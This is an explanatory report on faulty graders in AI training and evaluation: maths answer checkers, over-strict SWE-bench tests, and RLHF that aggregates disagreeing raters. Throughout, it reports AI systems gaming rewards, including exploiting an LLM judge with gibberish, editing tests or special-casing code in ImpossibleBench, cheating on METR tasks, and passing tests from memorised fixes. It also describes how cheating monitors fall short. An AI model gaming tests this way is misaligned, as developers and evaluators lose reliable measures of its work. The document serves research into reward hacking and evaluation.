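| Olympiad | 31.65 | 32.40 |
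| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 |

Nearly all the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues assembled from questions whose answers are hard to check. The average gain on the other three sets is 0.18 points. The researchers also chose training questions on which the checker was known to reject correct answers, so the effect would probably be smaller with an ordinary set of questions.

However, the test marking may have hidden some of the benefit. A language model marked HardVerify-Math, but Prime Verifier, the strict checker, marked the other three sets. If the second check had taught the model that it could write answers more freely, Prime Verifier would have marked some of those correct answers wrong in the tests too.

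A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 57.17 to 59.97, and less of that gain depended on HardVerify-Math.

In their experiment with form-dependent errors, Cai and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a checker designed to make mistakes. It rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in safe formats and 45 per cent in risky ones, such as decimals, and accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers in both. J is therefore 0.75 for the safe formats and 0.35 for the risky ones. Since both values are positive, the simple error model predicts slower learning, but the Qwen model's average score across six maths tests fell from 20.3 per cent before training to 17.6 per cent afterwards. The experiment did not separate false acceptances from false rejections, so the false acceptances may have caused part of the drop.

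### Why developers might keep a strict checker

An alternative to fixed rules is to have a language model judge whether two answers are equivalent. Cai and colleagues tried this with four models, using real checkers instead of artificial errors. All four had a lower average score after training with a judge alone than after training with rules. Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta, averaged 8.7 per cent with the judge, 15.9 with rules and 12.6 with no training.

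Judges recognise more forms of a correct answer than rule-based checkers do, but they also accept more wrong answers, and a model in training can learn which ones. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to be better at recognising equivalent answers, then used it to review answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Training appeared normal for about 450 steps. Then the rewards rose sharply, and GPT-4o's marks for the same answers later fell steeply. The model had learned to give meaningless or nearly empty answers that the judge accepted. The best version of the model saved during that run averaged 55.6 per cent, only slightly above the 55.0 from rules alone. With another set of training questions, the average was 55.5 with the judge and 58.7 with rules alone.

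The group scores help explain why such a discovery spreads. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard question are wrong, but the judge accepts one that is gibberish. The gibberish scores +2.65 and the rest score −0.38, the same numbers as when the checker rejects one of eight correct answers, with the signs reversed. But training makes a rejected form rarer, so wrongful rejections tend to decrease, whereas it makes an accepted trick more common, so wrongful acceptances increase.

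Gupta and Joshi cite an extreme example from an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

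By that standard, the checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 is probably not very dangerous, because an answer off by exactly one is hardly easier to produce than the right one, whereas gibberish can be produced without doing any mathematics.

Even without such tricks, false acceptances seem somewhat worse. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Rad and colleagues on programming tasks, in which random errors reduced J to 0.3. The trained model scored 20.8 with no errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

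A developer therefore can't choose a checker by J alone. A rule-based checker that rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.9. So does a judge that rejects 3 per cent of correct answers and accepts 7 per cent of wrong ones. If a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, the 7 per cent will rise during training and the rule-based checker is the better choice. This argument is weaker where the rules fail badly, as on the science questions, because a checker that rejects half of all correct answers discards much of the training signal.

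### Repairs compared

An answer that passes a rule-based checker is almost certainly right, so a developer can have a model review only the rejections. TinyV, a reviewer with 1.5 billion parameters, outputs only "true" or "false" and added 6 per cent overhead to training. Huang and colleagues use the same approach in what they call a hybrid checker. Their most successful reviewer was a general-purpose model of the same size that writes out its reasoning first. It raised the average score across six maths tests from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7 per cent longer.

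Cai and colleagues propose leaving the verdicts as they are and changing how training uses them. Their simpler version needs only an estimate of the false-rejection rate, which they get by sending a small random sample of rejections to TinyV. If the rate is 0.2, an accepted answer counts +0.2 and a rejected one −0.8. A correct answer, which the checker accepts four times in five, then averages

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

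If the checker also accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers, a wrong answer averages

0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7

The difference between the two averages is J, so training moves in the right direction on average. But the correction can't identify which rejections were mistakes, and a correct answer that the checker rejects still counts −0.8. If a checker always rejects 45°, the model will therefore still learn to avoid degrees.

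| Repair | Gain over rules alone | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second check by TinyV (Xu and colleagues) | 2.6 and 2.8 points on two models | 6% |
| Hybrid with a reasoning model (Huang and colleagues) | 2.3 points on one model | 25.7% more training time |
| Gradient correction (Cai and colleagues) | 1.4 to 2.4 points on four models | Reviewing a sample of rejections |

The gains look alike, but they come from different models, questions and tests, so they do not rank the repairs.

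The results for second checks also conflict. When Cai and colleagues used TinyV to review rejections, without their correction, three of their four models scored lower than they had with rules alone. This may be because they trained on DeepScaleR, a set of questions whose answers are mostly easy to check. There are then few false rejections to correct, but the reviewer can still accept wrong answers. However, Huang and colleagues also used DeepScaleR when they got their gain of 2.3 points, with a different reviewer and a different model, so the questions can't be the whole explanation.

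Gradient correction raised the score from 17.6 to 31.9 in the experiment with form-dependent errors, even though those errors broke its central assumption. Ordinary group scoring would cancel the correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any uniform shift or stretch of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore skip that step in the corrected runs, which may account for some of the improvement.

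A reviewer also has to avoid being fooled by the model it is helping to train. Huang and colleagues tested reviewers on wrong answers designed to fool them. Every reviewer that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict was vulnerable to some degree, and one accepted 77.9 per cent of one kind of wrong answer. Larger models were usually, but not always, harder to fool. The reviewer that had produced the gain of 2.3 points accepted more than 20 per cent of the wrong answers of each of several kinds. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they were training was too weak to exploit these flaws, so a stronger one might.

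Judges that output only a verdict did much better. In the main tests, the two judges of this type accepted at most 1.1 per cent of any kind of misleading answer. When one of them was used as the reviewer to train a model, the model's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout. TinyV also outputs only a verdict, which may make it safer, but Gupta and Joshi note that its false-acceptance rate is unreported.

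The easiest fix is to change the rules themselves, starting with how they handle full stops and stray spaces. This creates no obvious new way for wrong answers to pass, since a full stop at the end of an answer never makes it wrong. Xin ran no training experiments, so the audit doesn't show how much a model would gain from the change.

### A narrow body of evidence

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. The models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The Llama model that Cai and colleagues trained is a partial exception. It gained 1.4 points from gradient correction, the smallest of their four gains.

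Qwen models are an awkward choice for measuring small effects. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard maths test, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse.

Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the questions before, since it can complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of their text. The random rewards may also have strengthened a style of reasoning it already had. Xu, Huang and Cai and their colleagues all include MATH-500 in their tests, and the gains they report from better checking are mostly between one and three points.

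## Coding tests that reject working programs, and specification gaming

Two programs can do the same job and differ in every line, so no rule can convert one into the other the way a rule often can with correct maths answers. Developers therefore check a program by running tests, each of which gives it some input and compares the result with an expected one. Like answer checkers, tests can be wrong because they require something that the task does not.

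The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that measures how well language models repair real software. AI companies came to report scores on a screened version of it whenever they launched a model.

### How a bug fix becomes a task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark turns past repairs into tasks. Each task starts with an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The researchers pair it with the pull request that resolved it, the set of changes that a developer submitted and the project accepted. A pull request usually contains both the repair and some new tests. The model gets the issue and the code from before the repair, but not the tests, and writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. The patch must pass the tests that failed before the original repair and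 passed after it. It must also pass tests that passed both before and after, which check that it hasn't broken anything else.

The problem is in the first group of tests. The developer wrote them to confirm that her own repair worked, so she had no reason to allow for other repairs. They may be perfectly good tests for her project, but they become over-specified when researchers reuse them to grade someone who has never seen her repair.

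In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect and asked whether he was missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting and warn anyone who still used it. The test requires that warning word for word, including the version number in which the setting would be removed, so a model that made the setting work instead would fail.

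### A function name that the task never mentions

The task pylint-4551 comes from Pylint, a project whose tool pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. If a type hint marked the variable a as text, he wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

There are many ways to write a patch that draws the diagram the user asked for. The developer who made the change wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the new tests begin by importing that function by name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows what happens when a model's patch has no function of that name. The import fails, and Python stops with an error before running any of the tests in the file. The patch may draw the diagram correctly, but no test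 checks it.

A model that gets no credit for answering 45° can learn to write π/4 instead. But nothing in the pylint-4551 issue points to the name get_annotation, so a model has to guess it or already know it.

### Why 59.4 per cent is not the rate for the whole benchmark

OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software developers, from a pool of 93, rated each of 1,699 tasks, and a task was removed if any of them found a serious fault. They flagged 61.1 per cent of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3 per cent in all. OpenAI admits that this rule probably removed some good tasks too, but about 540 remained, enough for the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified. With the same supporting software, GPT-4o's score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the screened one. Scores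 also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening had not merely removed the hard ones.

By February 2026 the best score had improved by only six points in six months, to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were to blame. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and gave each to at least six engineers. They found material flaws in 59.4 per cent, or 82 tasks:

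- In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests were too *narrow*, enforcing details of one particular solution, as in pylint-4551.
- In 18.8 per cent, they were too *wide*, checking for functions that the description did not mention.
- In the other 5.1 per cent, the flaws were of various other kinds.

A task from the mathematics library SymPy illustrates wide tests. One pull request fixed three separate problems with a function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only the last. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The project wanted all three fixed, but the other two fixes went beyond the task the models were given.

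OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests can cause such failures, so the sample was bound to contain a higher proportion of unfair tests than the full benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample. If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, the rate for all 500 would be 82/500, or 16.4 per cent. This is the lowest rate consistent with the audit, which sets no useful upper limit.

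Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to check the description and tests of all 500 tasks. They counted a task's tests as over-specified if both models judged that the tests would reject some correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write. This was the case for 23 per cent of the tasks. On 206 tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and earlier results, the method caught 89 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the good ones. Those were fairly clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline tasks.

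One of the tasks they flagged concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue is that a date-picking form crashes when someone submits an enormous year, but the test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the form already returned whatever the user had submitted. A developer who followed that precedent would fix the crash but still fail the test.

To find out how many rejected patches worked, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61 per cent passed. Some of these may be wrong patches that the weaker tests let through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches on those tasks also passed. If all the newly passing patches are correct, the 30 best entries on the leaderboard should each be credited with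 33 to 60 more tasks, which would raise their scores by up to 12 percentage points.

An unnecessary requirement does no harm if every solution happens to meet it. The method wrongly flagged four of the known good tasks. Their tests do require arbitrary details, such as a particular list order or the exact text of an error message, but nearly all the leading entries passed them because models tend to make the same choices as the original developer.

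### Telling the model more: SWE-Bench Pro

Benchmark designers can make a strict test fair without changing it by telling the model what the test requires. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a benchmark built partly on this idea. Experts rewrote each issue as a problem statement and a list of requirements, adding function names where needed, and checked that the tests were relevant. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

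In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews then examined those. In one, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent.

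Strict tests were one of four kinds of fault. Some descriptions left out requirements that nobody could have inferred, and others misled the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a description that called for one space when the hidden test expected two. The fourth fault was weak tests, which checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1 per cent.

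The published rates are easy to confuse because they cover different sets of tasks and different faults.

| Judged by | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's engineers, February 2026 | 138 of the 500 in Verified, chosen because o3 often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 flawed |
| Aggarwal and Hu's two models | All 500 in Verified | 23% over-specified |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | 286 of the 731 in Pro, chosen by a filter | 27.4% of the 731 broken |
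| OpenAI's engineers, July 2026 | The same 286 | 34.1% of the 731 broken |
| Aggarwal and Hu's two models | All 731 in Pro | 35% over-specified |

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks, up from 23.3 per cent eight months earlier. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little were the main fault in 69 tasks, so they can explain at most 69 of these passes. The model must have passed at least 36 others despite a test that was too strict or a description that was vague or misleading. Some of these passes may have been lucky guesses, and the engineers may have been too quick to call some tasks broken. The model may also have already had the solution. The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June because some models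 copied the fix from the project's recorded history.

### The parameter that GPT-5.2 remembered

A model can also have memorized the solution. In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed. In its written reasoning, it recalled that Django had added an edit_only parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" and guessed that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's code and release notes are public, so they were probably in its training data.

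This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact description for at least some tasks.

The edit_only patch works, so accepting it was correct. But a model that reasoned only from the description could write an equally good patch and fail, because the test requires details the description doesn't include. The test therefore rewards exposure to the benchmark, which its designers didn't want to measure. This can change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores.

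### The boat that never finished the race

A strict test can reject a program that works, whereas in specification gaming a system scores well without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

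Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as an example of *reward shaping*, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a distant goal. These rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based. In the simplest potential-based scheme, the agent gains points for moving forward and loses the same number for moving back, so any path that returns to its starting point gains nothing overall. The targets in the lagoon were not potential-based, because they gave points again on every lap.

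### What an omission costs, and when

The objective in CoastRunners left out what mattered most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled a robot whose objective includes only some of the attributes people value, and showed under what conditions such an omission must lead to a bad outcome.

In their example of a recommendation system, the four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The true value is their sum. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with invented starting values, that no attribute can fall below zero:

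| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As the proxy keeps rising, the true value first rises, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement, and then falls below its starting level.

If the true value had started at 12, ending at 14.1 would have been an improvement, so the general theorem needs a condition on how low an attribute the proxy omits can go. If at least one such attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually takes the true value below any given level.

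The theorem's other condition, on trade-offs, is that for any level of true value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. This typically holds when each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, or requires giving up more of the others. It fails, for example, when two attributes, x and y, are worth the same and trade one for one, so the true value is x + y and the limit is x + y ≤ 10. A robot that maximizes only x can keep increasing it forever by reducing y, but the true value can stay at 10 throughout.

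Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two repairs. The robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, which is safe in their model because people value every attribute in it. The sushi agent's world also contained changes that nobody minded, and preventing those changes caused the interference. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy, each time naming the attributes that matter most then. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. Combining the two repairs leads to the best outcome the resources allow.

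In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues use a test that needs no assumptions about diminishing returns. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks one behaviour above another when the true goal ranks them the other way round. For example, a robot cleans for an owner who cares equally about three rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Leaving something out of a proxy is therefore only sometimes harmless. They prove that if the agent can also randomise its behaviour freely, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks everything exactly as the true goal does or is indifferent to everything.

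### Tests that no correct program can pass

It is hard to measure how often language models game their tests, because a program that passes may be correct. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the task, so a program that passes cannot be correct.

The researchers began with 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 harder but more self-contained puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. In the *one-off* version, it changed a single expected result. For example, one puzzle is to count the numbers from 10 to 20 that are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. The correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test accepts only 3. In the *conflicting* version, the model kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result, so no consistent program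 can pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the code could still pass with the original fix or with no fix at all.

The agents could read and edit the tests. They had several attempts and received a report of what had failed after each one. They were told to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would score zero, so the pass rate measures how often agents gamed the tests. Agents passed by editing the tests or by writing code that gave the expected result only under test.

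| GPT-5's tasks and conditions | Share passed by gaming |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting, looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting, with an option to hand over to a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, loose instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, strict instructions | 1% |

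More capable models generally gamed more, although Anthropic's newer models did so less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Surprisingly, agents gamed more often on tasks that were easy in their original form.

A pass proves that the program departs from the description, but not that the model intended to deceive. In one case, a model kept an outdated option it was supposed to replace and gave compatibility with older code as the reason. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Another language model, checking for cheating, accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the gaming on the LiveCodeBench puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench.

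### 11.3 hours or more than 270

The models in ImpossibleBench are now more than a year old. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that gaming had made one of its main measurements, the 50 per cent time horizon, nearly useless for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. It does not show how long a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

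METR counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software, in some cases by finding out what the hidden tests expected. The estimate then depends on what to do with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
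|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three treatments is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown. Excluding such attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

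OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### When strictness causes gaming

The definition from Skalse and colleagues helps show how an overly strict test contributes to specification gaming. In a simple case, there is one task, and each program is either right or wrong and either passes or fails. If the test's only fault is an unnecessary requirement, every program that passes is right, so the test never ranks a wrong program above a right one. The ranking is also never reversed if the only fault is a missing check, because every program that fails is wrong. An agent may still submit a wrong program in this second case because it is easier to write, but it scores no higher than an agent that submits a right one. Only when a test has both faults can a wrong program pass while a right one fails, so that gaming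 the test scores higher than doing the task correctly.

The altered tests in ImpossibleBench are extreme examples, since they reject every correct program and accept some wrong ones. Ordinary coding tests can have both faults too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model try to write patches that passed the tests of 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified without solving the issue. The model found a passing patch that behaved differently from the original fix in 22.4 per cent of the tasks, and a stronger model did so in 57.8 per cent. A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, and the stronger model's rate falls to 21.8 per cent if we count only differences on cases that the issue described. The 49 tasks also came from two projects, so the rates may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

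Some evidence suggests that a model is more likely to game a test after failing it honestly. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, the average pass rate on the ordinary tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent, and gaming on the conflicting ones rose from 33 to 38 per cent. The instructions had a much larger effect. With the same tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. Letting models hand the problem to a person also greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's models, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. So an unfair test gives a model a reason to game, but whether the model does so also depends on its training and on what else it can do when it gets stuck.

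Gaming also happens when an honest solution would pass. The boat, for example, could have finished its race. Zhong and colleagues checked some of the transcripts their monitors had flagged on unaltered tasks, and most did show gaming. In such cases the test reveals a habit the model already had. This evidence is slightly weakened because some of the unaltered tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and have over-strict tests.

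Strictness probably matters most in training. In an ordinary SWE-bench evaluation the model never sees the tests, so it cannot tailor its patch to them and usually fails if they are too strict. In training, it is rewarded for attempts that pass, so over many rounds it can learn what the tests accept, as models do with maths answer checkers. Rajan examined 873 passing attempts that had been used to train an open coding model. Language-model reviewers judged 6.9 per cent of them to be wrong fixes, though nobody checked those judgments by hand.

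A program can pass its tests and still disappoint without any gaming. *SpecBench* (2026) compares scores on tests that an agent can see with scores on tests held back. One program scored 97 per cent on the visible tests and zero on the others because it had memorised the visible ones. More often, features worked separately but failed in combination, which is closer to poor workmanship. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes wrong passes due only to incomplete tests from those an agent gets by a shortcut, such as fitting its patch to the visible tests or looking up the original fix. A patch copied from the original fix is correct, so improving the tests would not catch it.

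### What better tests cost

The simplest protection is to hide the tests. In ImpossibleBench, this cut gaming almost to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, perhaps partly because agents can't meet requirements that appear only in the hidden tests. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss. Read-only access worked best for models that gamed mainly by editing tests, and it left other forms of gaming possible.

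Writing fairer tests takes skilled labour. The 2024 screening of SWE-bench needed about 5,100 ratings, and Aggarwal and Hu still flagged nearly a quarter of the tasks that passed. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro later spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. When he sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version, the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch.

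Language models find faults in tests much more easily than they fix them. Rajan's checks on SWE-bench cost under $15 in model fees, but when he had a model write new tests to close the gaps, 61.9 per cent of them rejected the original, correct fix. Adopting those tests without checking them would have replaced false acceptances with false rejections.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the same trade-off on a larger scale. The study generated stricter tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found on review that in 53 tasks the new tests enforced quirks of the original fix. After those tests were corrected, the stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. The study examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, so most of the tightening seems justified. It reports a false-rejection rate of 53/500, or 10.6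 per cent, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this is a share of tasks. The share of correct patches that the tests reject could be quite different.

OpenAI would prefer to stop building benchmarks from old pull requests and have experienced developers write new ones. In some fields it already uses trained reviewers instead of automatic tests, which it admits takes a lot of resources. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a measure that would take fewer resources, which is to require an audit trail with every published ranking. The trail would include the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on tasks known to be cleaner. Readers could then discount a failure caused by a hidden requirement such as the name get_annotation. Once these requirements are public, however, they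 may end up in the training data of the next models, which could then pass the tests from memory, as GPT-5.2 did.

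## Training language models on ratings from people who disagree

A test suite or answer checker can't grade a wedding speech, so developers who want a language model to write good ones often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They show people two speeches, ask which is better, and train the model on their choices. People often disagree, and both speeches may be good, but RLHF usually turns their votes into a single score for each speech, so one almost always ranks above the other.

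### How votes become a score

The first stage trains a *reward model*, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a number. Suppose it gives answers A and B the scores s(A) and s(B). The *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts these into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between two scores affects the probability. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, the gap that fits best is

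s(A) − s(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

The second stage trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Without any restraint it might drift towards gibberish that the reward model happens to like, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour:

score − β · KL(trained model; original model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and is zero if they haven't moved. The weight β works like the weight in the sushi agent's side-effect penalty, with the original model as the baseline.

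### Two equally likely answers

Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, and raters prefer A by 60 to 40. If the trained model gives A with probability p, its average reward after the penalty is

p · s(A) + (1 − p) · s(B) − β[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

Raising p increases the score but also the penalty. The best p is where the two effects balance:

s(A) − s(B) = β ln(p/(1 − p))

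The gap is ln 1.5, so the odds of giving A are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds of A | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

The model reproduces the raters' split when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it almost never produces B, even though four in ten raters preferred B. Asking more raters would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the 0.405 gap more precise.

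The result also depends on how often the original model gave A. If it did so only 20 per cent of the time, its odds of giving A would be 1 to 4, so the odds in the table would be divided by 4. With β at 0.1, the trained model would then give A about 94 per cent of the time.

Nearly always giving A can be a reasonable policy. If every user asks once, always giving A satisfies the 60 per cent who prefer it, while choosing at random in the raters' proportions satisfies only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Favouring A does harm when the model could have found out which answer a particular user wanted, or when someone asks for ten ideas and gets the same idea ten times.

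### Why raters disagree

A 60/40 split between answers A and B produces a score gap of ln 1.5 whatever its cause, so training has the same effect even when the model should behave differently. If every rater would prefer A on reflection, but many were tired and clicked on the wrong answer, the model should give A every time. If the question was how to get to Cambridge, and A gives directions to the one in England while B gives directions to the one in Massachusetts, the model should ask which one the user means. If A is brief and B is detailed, and raters differ in what they like, the model should find out which kind of answer the reader prefers.

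Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between people's judgments, whether they come from ambiguity, genuine disagreement or a question with several correct answers. She treats errors, such as slips of attention, separately. She avoids "disagreement" as a general term because it suggests that the views can't all be right. Raters will mostly agree on whether a picture contains a bird, but will often differ on whether a comment is toxic. She cites a study of how people judge what follows from a sentence, which found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of the data.

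Plank's paper is a position paper with no new experiments. She divides existing methods into those that resolve variation and those that embrace it. The first group includes taking a majority vote and discarding items on which raters disagree, which wastes data and can make a model worse. The second group trains on the individual labels, sometimes alongside the majority label. But most papers proposing such methods still test them against a single correct label, so the tests don't measure whether a model has learned the spread of opinion. Plank also regards separating errors from meaningful variation as an unsolved problem.

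Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, group all these cases as *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions she was following, or a lapse of attention. They show that if the noise from random mistakes is independent from one answer to the next and has the same, not too irregular, distribution for every answer, then with enough data the scores rank answers by their average value to raters. Pooling votes therefore works well for the kind of disagreement developers usually mean by noise, but it can fail when raters want different things.

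### The voting rule inside the score

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on the ratings makes the chatbot mention it less.

Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 units. Including the information is then worth an average of 3.2 units per user (−0.8 + 4). But users vote 80 to 20 against including it, which produces a score gap of ln 4. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the model leaves the grant out with odds of about a million to one.

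A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking of answers by average value, even with unlimited data. They also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always safe, since it lets a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

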